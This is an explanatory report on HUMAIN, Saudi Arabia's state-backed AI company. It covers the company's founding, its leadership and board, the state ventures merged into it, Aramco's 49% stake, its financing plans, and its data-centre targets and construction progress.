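# HUMAIN: the founding, leadership and strategy of Saudi Arabia's national AI company

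## The launch of May 2025 and the people in charge

HUMAIN is an artificial intelligence company based in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it on 12 May 2025. PIF owns 51% of the company, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has held the other 49% since November 2026. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the board, and Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American technology executive, runs the company. HUMAIN builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops AI models and sells applications that run on them. In an October 2025 interview carried by Egypt Independent, Amin said he aimed to make Saudi Arabia third in the world in AI, after the United States and China.

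As of December 2026, the company is less than nineteen months old. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists its products on the market, including the Humain Chat application, the Horizon line of computers and the Humain One workplace software. The data centres are much further from completion. HUMAIN plans 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and most of the spending is still to come. Most recently, on 12 November, the chief executive promised to roll out the company's AI stack in December and launch HUMAIN+ in 2027, according to *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026).

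PIF is large even among sovereign funds. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) puts its assets at $900 billion. Besides earning a return, PIF supplies much of the money for Vision 2030, the Crown Prince's economic programme to reduce Saudi Arabia's heavy dependence on oil. It sets up companies in industries that the kingdom lacks, and it reports investing more than $199 billion inside the country between 2021 and 2025 (PIF, 2026). The Crown Prince chairs the fund and, as prime minister, also heads the government.

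### What PIF announced

PIF's own statement is the best source for the launch. FTI Consulting, which distributes material in the United States on PIF's behalf, had to file a full copy in the US Department of Justice's register of work for foreign governments. The filing, OMalia (2025), in *FYI*, is an email sent at 8:32 on the morning of the launch, with the statement pasted below a short covering note.

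PIF wrote that HUMAIN would operate and invest across the AI value chain as a "unified operating company". The value chain here means everything between a data centre's power supply and the application on a customer's screen. An operating company runs its business itself, whereas a holding company mainly owns shares in other firms. Several Saudi state bodies were already working on AI, and "unified" meant that PIF wanted one company to do it.

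HUMAIN was to coordinate the country's data centre projects, buy hardware, speed up the adoption of AI and offer an Arabic large language model (a program trained on text to write and answer questions). PIF called this model, ALLaM, one of the most powerful of its kind in the world but attached no test results. It named energy, healthcare, manufacturing and financial services as the sectors to serve, and hoped the company would also produce Saudi intellectual property and attract foreign talent and investors.

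PIF justified building all this in Saudi Arabia by citing the kingdom's location between three continents, its growing economy and its young population at ease with technology. It also cited the 2024 Global AI Index, which had ranked the kingdom first for government AI strategy. That ranking measures plans, so a country can come first while owning very little computing power. PIF's statement does not include a budget, a figure for data centre capacity, a deadline or the name of a chief executive.

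In the covering note, OMalia passed the news to a contact "as you prepare for President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia this week". Trump arrived the next day and attended a Saudi-US investment forum. The Arab News opinion piece *Saudi crown prince helps HUMAIN to localize super-intelligent chips in Saudi Arabia* (2025) called the timing intentional and linked it to the previous US administration's limits on advanced chip exports. This is plausible, since Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2025) that Saudi Arabia had lobbied consistently since Trump took office to get off the restricted list. Egan worried that Washington would give up the restrictions in exchange for short-term trade deals. A new company headed by the Crown Prince gave American chip makers a single Saudi buyer, and HUMAIN had agreements with several of them by the end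 of the week of Trump's visit.

PIF's statement confirms that HUMAIN was founded on 12 May 2025, and in August 2026 PIF again listed it among the companies it had launched in 2025. Some websites date the founding to 2024, possibly because work on parts of what became HUMAIN began before the launch.

### The four layers

HUMAIN calls itself a "full-stack" company. A stack, in computing, is a set of layers in which each one runs on the layer below. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* reported four of them on launch day, and PIF and Aramco described the same four in the joint statement that Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, reproduces:

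- Data centres: the buildings, with their power supply and cooling.
- Computing infrastructure and cloud: the processors inside those buildings, and the service through which customers rent time on them.
- AI models: ALLaM above all.
- Applications: finished products for companies, government offices and the public.

A Saudi bank that wants an assistant to answer customers in Arabic could buy the application from HUMAIN, which would run it on its own model and processors, in its own building. HUMAIN would earn money at every level, and the bank's data would stay in the country. A foreign cloud provider might want only the building and bring its own processors.

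HUMAIN set out from its first day to combine data centres, models and applications, which few companies do well. Vanderbilt points out in *Humain stock, careers, ownership, and investability*, an unofficial guide for investors, that each layer has its own economics and risks. A landlord for data centres needs cheap capital and long contracts. A developer of models needs researchers, who are scarce everywhere, and an application business needs customers willing to change how they work.

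### Tareq Amin and the senior team

Amin became HUMAIN's chief executive on 13 May 2025, the day after the launch, according to Bridgemena's *Tareq Amin Appointed CEO of “Humain” to Boost Saudi Arabia’s AI Leadership* (2025). His background is in telephone networks. He was in charge of technology development at Reliance Jio, the Indian mobile operator, and later chief executive of Rakuten Mobile, the mobile network of the Japanese internet group Rakuten, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin*. In August 2021 he launched a sister company, Rakuten Symphony. The technology conference LEAP describes its purpose as selling mobile operators around the world a highly automated platform for running their networks.

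At Rakuten, Amin ran a mobile network that needed heavy spending on equipment, then tried to turn the know-how into a product for export. HUMAIN's plan is similar, with data centres in place of phone masts. Amin has no background in AI research, so the models depend on other people. His last job before HUMAIN was chief executive of Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the oil company that now owns 49% of HUMAIN.

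TelecomTV's *Telecom vets join Tareq Amin at Saudi’s new AI venture* gives the backgrounds of HUMAIN's first senior hires, made in 2025. Yaser Al-Onaizan, who had worked at Amazon and IBM Research and led the language-model effort at Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, became deputy chief executive and head of data and models. Khalid Alodhaibi, who took charge of technology, had also worked at the National Center, after AT&T and IBM. George Nazi, who took over applications, had held senior posts at BT and Google Cloud and came from the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), another PIF company. Jeff Thomas, founder of the British firm Ark Data Centres, took charge of the data centre business. Three of the four had worked for Saudi state AI bodies, which is at least as telling as the telecoms experience TelecomTV emphasised. HUMAIN was therefore taking on the state's AI people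 as well as its projects.

Nazi left after SCAI's integration into HUMAIN and stepped away from operating roles altogether, according to People Matters' *George Nazi steps down as CEO of SCAI*. Al-Onaizan was still deputy chief executive around the middle of 2026, according to The Org's staff list, *HUMAIN*. The list also includes Ali Siddiqui as technology chief for infrastructure and cloud, Steve Plimsoll as head of strategy, James Emerson as head of legal affairs and compliance, and Dirk Karl as head of procurement. Thomas and Alodhaibi don't appear there, but their absence proves little because the list is incomplete and partly out of date. It still names Plimsoll as acting marketing chief, although Abeer Al Qadi had already taken over that role, according to Campaign Middle East's *PIF’s HUMAIN appoints Abeer Al Qadi as Chief Marketing Officer*. Hani Alahdal, from the Saudi telecoms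 group stc, has joined as head of human resources, People Matters reports. Amin was giving interviews as chief executive in September 2026.

The board's membership is harder to establish. Vanderbilt, working from HUMAIN's leadership page in May 2026, describes directors with ties to PIF, the economy and communications ministries, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), Aramco and Sanabil, a PIF investment company. At least one director with ties to Aramco was therefore on the board some months before Aramco held any shares. When the purchase closed in November, the two owners announced no change of directors in their joint statement, and the Saudi business daily Al Eqtisadiah (2026) reported only that both would oversee HUMAIN's growth plans. The purchase brought in no owner from outside the Saudi state, and the two owners are linked through Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who is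 both governor of PIF and chairman of Aramco, according to his entry in Reliance Industries' *Board of Director*.

### A chairman with three offices

The Crown Prince heads HUMAIN's board, its main shareholder, PIF, and the Saudi government. In most large companies, the board oversees the managers, the shareholders can replace the board, and a separate government sets the rules. If HUMAIN's managers wanted to build one more gigawatt, the project would cost about $11 billion to $12 billion, based on the usual industry cost of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt that Amin gives in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026). The board would have to approve it, PIF would probably have to provide some of the capital, and government bodies would have to provide land and a grid connection. The Crown Prince would be the most senior person at each step. The ministers on the board serve in his government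 and seem unlikely to outvote him.

In the same interview, Amin said he keeps construction in step with signed business. HUMAIN borrows to build, and lenders first want to know who the offtaker is, meaning the customer that has already committed to buy the capacity. He added that if "His Royal Highness" asked him to accelerate, "I will absolutely accelerate".

Any chief executive might say something similar about a chairman, and Amin was describing a contingency, with no sign that such a request had come. But an ordinary chairman who wanted to build ahead of demand would have to persuade lenders or shareholders. The Crown Prince could in principle supply the money from the fund he chairs, so the commercial rule Amin described holds for as long as he is content with it.

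Amin himself makes much of the practical case for the arrangement. At a PIF forum in February 2026, he said that "AI is an energy game" and that Saudi Arabia has plenty of power, land, connectivity and water, Zawya reported. In Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN*, he also cites favourable regulation, including rules on where data must stay. He told Martin that neither land nor grid capacity worried him. In Fast Company Middle East, he describes working closely with policymakers so that technology and regulation advance together. In MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026), the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, links the kingdom's progress in AI to the Crown Prince's support and directives.

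Both men answer to the Crown Prince, so their praise is weak evidence, but the argument behind it is reasonable. A data centre needs a site, a power connection, permits and a great deal of money at about the same time, and a company whose chairman runs the government should get them sooner than a private developer. However, Saudi Arabia would have cheap energy and empty land whoever chaired the company. The money is also less open-ended than it was. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has been explicit that its companies must draw less on the state.

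The most detailed criticism comes from a 95-page report by Human Rights Watch (2024), which found that one person effectively controls Saudi Arabia's state wealth and uses it in a largely arbitrary and highly personal way. Joey Shea, a researcher at the organisation, spoke of "unchecked control" over PIF. The organisation also accused the fund of facilitating and benefiting from human rights abuses. JURIST's *HRW* (2024), a summary of the findings, adds that most of PIF's top administrators are either the Crown Prince or his advisers and allies, and that the fund is among the least transparent of its kind. A Human Rights Watch (2024) commentary the following month argued that a ruler with a central stream of revenue, such as oil, can spend without answering to anyone, which leads to bad economic decisions and corruption.

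All of this predates HUMAIN, so it is evidence about the owner and only indirectly about the company. But in launch week, The African Mirror's *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions* included HUMAIN in a warning that the kingdom's AI plans could harm human rights.

The nearest precedent for judging whether money spent this way is spent well is PIF's giga-projects, the huge building schemes that the fund pays for under the same chairman. They too had land, state money and the Crown Prince's backing. *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* (Hancock, 2026) reports that PIF disclosed an $8 billion writedown on them in August 2025. Backing from the top can therefore get a project started without making it profitable. PIF did publish the loss, however, which a wholly opaque fund would not have done.

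HUMAIN itself publishes far less. Vanderbilt went through the official sources in May 2026 and found no figures for revenue, profit, valuation, total capital spending or number of employees. Outsiders can't tell from these sources whether the company makes money on anything it sells.

A stock market listing would do the most to change this. Davis expects it to bring "audited disclosure", and Hancock notes that companies listed in two countries usually face heavier reporting duties. The prospectus would also have to cover HUMAIN's dealings with its shareholders, which may be its most interesting section given who the two owners are. Amin said in October 2025 that he wanted to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. In September 2026 he was recruiting people to prepare for the listing, but HUMAIN had not announced a firm timetable or the size of the offering.

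## The state ventures merged into HUMAIN, and who pays for it

When PIF promised a "unified operating company" in May 2025, the Saudi state's AI staff and equipment were spread across several organisations. PIF owned an AI company, SCAI. SDAIA had a team building Arabic language models, and Aramco had a technology subsidiary with a working data centre. NEOM, the new city planned for the kingdom's north-west, had a technology arm, Tonomus. HUMAIN has drawn on all of them, sometimes by taking over a business and sometimes only by hiring people. The difference matters to potential lenders and shareholders because a business comes with its contracts, software and debts, while an engineer who changes jobs brings mainly know-how.

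### SCAI, SDAIA, Aramco Digital and Tonomus

SCAI is the clearest case of HUMAIN taking over a whole business, because both SCAI and its former owner confirmed the transfer. PIF owned SCAI outright. People Matters reports that George Nazi, who ran the company from early 2024, described its job as building AI capability under Saudi control and training local talent. In a joint statement of 28 October 2025, PIF and Aramco (2025) confirmed that SCAI had recently been transferred to HUMAIN. SCAI (2025) announced on its website that it was now part of HUMAIN, calling this "more than a merger". A year later, Al Eqtisadiah again reported that PIF had transferred ownership of the company. PIF and Aramco gave no price in their statement, and PIF had little need for one because it owned both companies.

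How SDAIA's model team moved to HUMAIN is harder to trace. PIF transferred SCAI's shares, but SDAIA is a government authority and has no shares to transfer. Yaser Al-Onaizan, now HUMAIN's deputy chief executive, used to run SDAIA's research arm, the National Center for AI. He led more than 600 scientists and engineers there and launched ALLaM with IBM and Microsoft, according to Constellation Research's *Yaser Al-Onalzan*. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* reports that SDAIA's model developers were merged into HUMAIN, which also took over developing and selling ALLaM. HUMAIN says its 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model builds on the center's earlier ones, and that the team behind the model and its chat application includes more than 120 AI specialists.

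The two headcounts measure different things, but they suggest that HUMAIN took the language-model group and not the whole center. There is good evidence that the project and its leader moved, but only weak evidence that any legal rights in the earlier models were transferred.

Aramco Digital may be the most valuable of these ventures. Aramco launched it in early 2023 to sell technology to other companies and planned to invest $1.9 billion over three years, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). With Amin as chief executive, it partnered with the American chip designer Groq and committed to building the world's largest cluster for inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests. The data centre went online in early 2025 with 19,000 of Groq's chips, which Groq calls language processing units. Middle East AI News' *Aramco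 to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* reports that Aramco announced another $1.5 billion for its expansion in February 2025.

If HUMAIN has received this data centre, it has gained a large computing facility that was already running. Neither SCAI nor the SDAIA team is known to have brought one. The newsletter treated both Aramco Digital and the Groq centre as part of the planned deal, but noted that PIF and Aramco had given no details. When the deal closed a year later, the two owners' statement, which Abdel Azim reproduces, referred only to "AI, compute, and digital assets". "Compute" seems most likely to mean the Groq centre, since leaving it out would be odd, but this is a guess. Aramco Digital may have moved as a company, in parts or not at all.

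HUMAIN drew on Aramco's people before the deal. Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* mentions expertise from Aramco Digital, and Middle East AI News reports, in a single sentence, that HUMAIN brought in AI experts from Aramco Digital and NEOM's Tonomus. For Tonomus, this is slim evidence and concerns only staff. It doesn't suggest that NEOM gave up a company, a data centre or software.

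HUMAIN has also bought a business from outside the Saudi state. In February 2026 HUMAIN (2026) announced a controlling stake in ai.io, a London sports technology company, and used it to launch a division called HUMAIN Sport. One of ai.io's products, 3DAT, analyses an athlete's movements from ordinary video, including phone footage, without markers on the body. Another, aiScout, scores footballers from phone video to help clubs find new talent. HUMAIN disclosed neither the price nor the exact size of the stake. The purchase gives HUMAIN finished products to sell in the applications layer, but has little to do with its main business of building and filling data centres.

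### How Aramco came to own 49%

The Aramco deal took a year. On 28 October 2025, PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet, which set out the main terms but left either side free to walk away. Aramco would acquire a "significant minority stake" in HUMAIN, PIF would keep the majority, and both would contribute AI assets, capabilities and people. They still had to sign definitive agreements and obtain regulatory approval.

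The deal closed on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The "significant minority" is 49%, which Aramco holds through a wholly owned subsidiary. In return, Aramco is putting about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash into HUMAIN during 2026, along with the unnamed assets.

These figures aren't enough to work out HUMAIN's value, because Aramco's payment for its 49% stake includes assets as well as $2.6 billion in cash, and nobody outside the deal knows what the assets are worth. Based on the cash alone, the whole company would be worth about $5.3 billion ($2.6 billion divided by 0.49). Counting the assets would raise that to about $7.3 billion if they were worth $1 billion, or $11.4 billion if they were worth $3 billion. The cash figure also covers only 2026, and the owners haven't said whether Aramco owes more later.

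HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's company xAI is another reason to doubt the $5.3 billion figure. Aramco's cash goes into HUMAIN and not to PIF, so the figure already includes the $2.6 billion. Without it, HUMAIN would have been worth only $2.7 billion before the deal, less than it had already put into xAI alone. This doesn't prove the figure wrong, because HUMAIN may have borrowed some of the money for xAI. But it does suggest that the assets were worth a good deal, or that the two owners didn't set the price the way strangers would.

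The Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan is governor of PIF and chairman of Aramco. The price of a deal between them is therefore weaker evidence of HUMAIN's worth than a price paid by an independent investor, because a high or low price mostly moves money between state-controlled entities. But Aramco is only majority state-owned, as Business Standard's *Saudi Aramco Q3 net profit rises 35% on higher oil prices* (2026) notes. Its private shareholders have also paid for part of HUMAIN, and they have good reason to ask which assets Aramco gave up and at what value.

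Aramco can easily afford the cash. It generated $28.2 billion of free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). HUMAIN's $2.6 billion is about 9% of that. A rich co-owner is useful to PIF, which has less cash to spare. But the kingdom's AI company now depends more directly on oil profits, even though Vision 2030 is supposed to reduce the kingdom's dependence on oil.

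The case that Aramco brings more than money rests on its experience with AI. By late 2025 it had identified 442 uses for AI in its operations and deployed more than 200 systems, Al Eqtisadiah reports. In a trial at the Fadhili gas plant between October 2024 and April 2025, an AI system that learned by trial and error cut the use of purification materials and steam by 10% to 15% and energy use by about 5%. Aramco then adopted it permanently. The company put the financial value of its AI systems at SAR 9.8 billion ($2.6 billion) in 2025, up 45% in a year. That figure includes spending it avoided as well as money it earned, so it isn't the same as profit.

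The newspaper argues that this experience could help HUMAIN with one of the industry's hardest problems, moving from building data centres and models to selling profitable services. That seems partly right, since Aramco is itself a large industrial customer and knows what such customers need. But much of its success comes from decades of data on its own wells and plants, which a bank or a hospital can't use. Aramco's venture arms have also backed AI companies such as China's Zhipu AI and the American cloud provider Together AI, but the newspaper points out that HUMAIN doesn't automatically get rights to those companies' technology.

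Aramco also expects to be a customer and to run industrial applications on HUMAIN's infrastructure. That should give HUMAIN steady income, but it will also make HUMAIN's sales figures harder to interpret, since an order from a 49% owner is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an outside company.

### Borrowing the other 70%

Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of HUMAIN's financing and third parties 70%. In September 2026 he told Martin that HUMAIN hadn't reached that split but was getting close, though he didn't give the current figures. Building 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion at the industry average he quotes. At a 30/70 split, PIF and Aramco would supply about $10 billion to $11 billion of that, and lenders and outside investors $23 billion to $25 billion.

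Data centre developers normally borrow heavily, because a long contract with a creditworthy tenant gives lenders a predictable income to lend against. The risk is that developers owe interest even if the buildings aren't full. Hancock reports that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion as a whole will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers deliver about half the capacity they have announced.

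The largest outside commitment that Amin names is $3 billion from Blackstone, the American investment firm. Blackstone is investing through its data centre company, AirTrunk, to develop data centres across Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News. PIF and Aramco hold all of HUMAIN's shares, so Blackstone has no stake in HUMAIN itself.

HUMAIN has also arranged financing from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state lender. In January 2026 the two announced a framework for up to $1.2 billion to develop 250 megawatts of data centre capacity. In November they signed the first financing agreements, worth SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million), according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These loans come to little more than half of the maximum announced in January. The money can pay for graphics processors (the chips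 that do most AI computing), substations and grid connections.

Infra isn't a shareholder, so Amin could count its loans towards his 70%, but it has ties to HUMAIN's owners. Its chairman is Faisal Alibrahim, the minister of economy and planning, who also served on Aramco's audit committee in 2025, according to the annual report of Saudi Aramco (2026). Al-Rumayyan attended the signing. Because the same few officials are involved with the borrower, its owners and the lender, the loans are weak evidence of the terms HUMAIN could get from a foreign bank.

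A better test would be the $2.5 billion fund for new data centres that HUMAIN was looking to raise from Saudi and global investors in September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites. Even if HUMAIN raises all of it, and Blackstone and Infra provide everything they have discussed, the total would be $6.7 billion, less than a third of what Amin's ratio requires from third parties.

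PIF's finances explain much of the push for outside money. Martin (2026) reports in *HUMAIN prepares to go public* that PIF is telling its companies to draw less on the state amid a cash squeeze and falling returns. Aramco's entry eases the pressure on PIF, but most of the cost Aramco takes on still falls on the state, its majority owner.

Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a Washington advisory firm, gave Hancock a different explanation. HUMAIN depends on American chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. The United Arab Emirates recently gained an export status that lets its AI company, G42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, but Saudi Arabia does not have that status. Soliman thinks HUMAIN is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different kinds of investor. If PIF only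 needs cash, a Saudi pension fund or an Asian bank could provide it. Reassuring the US government would require American shareholders, and so far American investors have funded HUMAIN's projects but own none of its shares.

War has made Saudi data centres harder to finance. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and Amazon had to move customers' work to other regions. Lenders now have to consider whether a Saudi data centre could be destroyed before its loan is repaid.

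### A listing in mid-construction

Amin aims to list HUMAIN in Riyadh and New York by 2029, which would bring in ordinary investors. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal sees two financial advantages besides better disclosure. HUMAIN would never have to repay shareholders' money as it would a loan, and a public record of results should make lenders more comfortable and its debt cheaper. The difficulty Davis sees is "sequencing". If HUMAIN listed in 2029, most of its capital spending would still be to come. Some buildings would be finished, but investors would mainly be buying a construction programme and would have to trust that the later sites earn as much as the first ones.

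Selling shares early would raise money when HUMAIN needs it for construction, but probably at a lower price, because investors will want compensation for the risk. If HUMAIN waits until more of the construction is finished, the listing will come too late to pay for that work.

The new ownership split also limits how many new shares HUMAIN can sell to the public. In October 2025, PIF and Aramco said that PIF would continue to own the majority of HUMAIN, but PIF now has only 51%. If HUMAIN had 100 shares and issued two more to the public, PIF's 51 shares would be exactly half of the total and no longer a majority. PIF could buy new shares alongside the public, but that would use money it wants to save. Aramco could sell some of its shares instead, but the proceeds would go to Aramco, not HUMAIN. HUMAIN could also issue shares with weaker voting rights, which some investors dislike. Otherwise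 PIF would have to accept a smaller stake and rely on Aramco to keep HUMAIN under state control. Neither PIF nor Amin has said which option they will choose.

### Investing in other companies

HUMAIN is investing in other companies while it looks for money itself. Its largest known investment is the $3 billion it put into xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then absorbed xAI and went public, so HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. Martin calls this an early win and says the timing was good. HUMAIN hasn't said what the shares are worth or whether it can sell them, but they are publicly traded, which could help if the construction budget runs short.

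The investment also comes with a plan for HUMAIN and xAI to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN borrows against customers' advance commitments, and lenders like tenants that are well-known AI developers. But HUMAIN helped to finance xAI, and if some of xAI's future rent comes from that money, the contract is weaker evidence of what customers would pay on their own. If xAI filled the buildings and kept paying for years, that would still be some evidence of demand.

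HUMAIN wants to do the same on a larger scale. In 2025 it outlined a $10 billion venture fund for AI companies around the world. The fund had not started by September 2026, when Amin said it could launch by the end of the year and be larger than planned. Companies that take the money must commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to setting up a workforce in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. HUMAIN also plans a separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, to invest in AI companies inside Saudi Arabia.

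Soliman calls the larger fund "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The policy has some logic, because young AI companies spend much of what they raise on computing. Part of HUMAIN's investment would therefore come back as revenue, and the country would gain jobs and expertise. But the most sought-after start-ups can raise money without promising to move any of their work to Riyadh, so the condition may attract companies with fewer choices. If one of them failed, HUMAIN would be left with both worthless shares and unused data-centre capacity.

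The fund would also need $10 billion, which is almost four times the cash that Aramco is putting in this year and about as much as the two shareholders would have to contribute for the whole 3 gigawatts under Amin's ratio. Unless outside investors provide most of that money, HUMAIN will have to choose between buying stakes in its customers and building the data centres they are supposed to use.

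## The compute and market-share targets, and what has been built

HUMAIN is raising this money to build 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Soon after the launch, Amin had told the Financial Times that HUMAIN wanted 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM. In June 2025, at an event hosted by the American chip maker AMD, he gave the 2034 target as 6 gigawatts. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025) presents both targets as belonging to HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD. This is probably a mistake, because AMD expected only up to 500 megawatts over five years.

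HUMAIN's 2030 target rose from 1.9 to 3 gigawatts, but it is unclear exactly when. In an interview published on 7 September 2026, Amin told Martin that HUMAIN had "declared" a build towards 3 gigawatts, but he didn't say by when. Two days later, Hancock still reported targets of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. PIF and Aramco gave the target as 3 gigawatts by 2030 in their statement of 1 November, which Abdel Azim reproduces. Amin's wording suggests that the target changed before September and that Hancock had the older figure.

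Part of the increase could also come from a change in what HUMAIN counts. A data centre needs electricity for cooling as well as for its computers, and HUMAIN hasn't said whether its gigawatts cover both. Infra, the state lender, wants the data centres it finances to draw at most 1.4 megawatts in total for every megawatt that reaches the computers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At that ratio, sites drawing 3 gigawatts would deliver about 2.1 gigawatts to their computers, not far above the old target. There is no direct evidence that HUMAIN switched measures.

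### What "third-largest" would mean

Amin's goal is for HUMAIN to rank third behind the United States and China. He also gave this goal in an August 2025 CNBC interview, carried in Newsio's *Saudi AI firm Humain is pouring billions into data* (2025). The goal is hard to test because it ranks a company against two countries. If it ranks companies, HUMAIN would have to overtake nearly all the big American cloud providers, which seems out of reach. If it ranks countries, other companies' Saudi data centres count too, so HUMAIN could reach the target partly through its competitors' work.

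Amin probably means countries. Even then, Saudi Arabia first has to pass the United Arab Emirates, which had the most data centre power in the Middle East in September 2025, with Saudi Arabia second, according to Mai Barakat of S&P Global. The UAE is also building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project with OpenAI and other American companies.

HUMAIN's more precise goal is to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put it third, Kahn (2025) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*. Barakat describes the same 6% as a share of the world's AI workload. Computing power is the capacity of the machines and workload is what customers run on them, so a data centre running at half capacity would count fully towards the first but only half towards the second. Neither is the same as megawatts, because newer chips do more work with the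 same electricity.

Comparing megawatts is still the only way to check the goal, even roughly. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) estimates that the world had less than 25 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in late 2025 and will have about 100 gigawatts by 2030. HUMAIN's 3 gigawatts would then be 3% of the total, and its old target of 1.9 gigawatts would have been just under 2%. Six gigawatts would be 6%, but HUMAIN doesn't plan to have that much until 2034, so it would reach its 6% goal only if global capacity almost stopped growing after 2030. If global capacity reached 150 gigawatts by 2034, HUMAIN would have 4%. Analysys Mason lists work on one of HUMAIN's joint ventures among its client projects, so it has no obvious reason to make the company look small.

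### What a megawatt costs

EnterpriseAM reports that in 2025 Amin estimated all 6.6 gigawatts would cost about $77 billion. That is about $11.7 million per megawatt, within the range of $11 million to $12 million he gave Martin more than a year later.

These figures almost certainly leave out the chips. Amin called his rate the industry average for building data centres, and said that the large cloud companies buy their own graphics processors (GPUs) for the sites HUMAIN builds for them. One of HUMAIN's own projects suggests the same. In October 2026 it invited bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre at Al-Saad in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the engineering and construction contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, which leaves little for processors.

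The chips cost at least as much again. One of Infra's November loans provides up to $293 million for GPUs that will draw about 25 megawatts, or $11.7 million per megawatt by Nexithon Technologies' calculation. The actual price may be higher, since lenders often finance only part of a purchase. HUMAIN's $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts comes to $20 million per megawatt, which looks more like the price of buildings and chips together.

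Fully equipped, 3 gigawatts would therefore cost about $70 billion. HUMAIN would pay half of that if all its tenants brought their own chips, but it also wants to run its own cloud service, which requires it to buy chips. The more capacity HUMAIN uses itself, the further its spending will rise above the $33 billion to $36 billion that Amin's rate implies.

### From agreements to building sites

HUMAIN announced its first big agreements within days of its launch. EnterpriseAM reports that they were worth $23 billion and that the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Qualcomm were among the partners. Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips for a single supercomputer, according to Fortune. AMD planned up to another 500 megawatts over the same period. Barakat values the AWS partnership at $5 billion. Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN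 sharpens AI playbook* (2025) reports that HUMAIN became the first customer for Qualcomm's new AI chips in October 2025, with plans for 200 megawatts.

Most of this was only planned. AMD listed its 500 megawatts among its "forward-looking statements", the legal term American companies use for expectations that may not come true. At the end of October 2025, the US government had still not publicly approved the Nvidia exports.

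In November, during the Crown Prince's visit to the United States, the Commerce Department approved the export of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Kahn reports. In the same week, HUMAIN announced a deal with Nvidia and Amazon to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, alongside the xAI project. It also announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The approval covered only a small part of what HUMAIN said it would buy.

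The building sites are at very different stages. Subramani (2025) reports in *Humain kicks off two 100MW AI campuses in Saudi Arabia* that HUMAIN had started on campuses in Riyadh and Dammam, each with 100 megawatts at first, and planned to open the first phase in the second quarter of 2026. Amin had earlier described two campuses with eleven 200-megawatt data centres between them. Their combined 2.2 gigawatts would exceed the whole 2030 target at the time. HUMAIN had AI systems running in the kingdom by the end of August 2026, but it is unclear whether they are in these buildings.

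The largest site is Al-Saad, where HUMAIN plans a 6-gigawatt campus on 24 square kilometres. MEED Projects' *Humain - 6GW AI Data Centre Campus in Riyadh* (2026), an entry in a database of construction schemes, put progress at zero in May 2026. Its completion date of November 2029 is hard to believe, since HUMAIN itself aims for only half that capacity a year later. In September HUMAIN chose a contractor for the campus infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), under "early contractor involvement", in which a builder joins while the design is still under way. HUMAIN's October tender for 100 megawatts, with an option for 100 more, is therefore a better guide to what it will build there soon.

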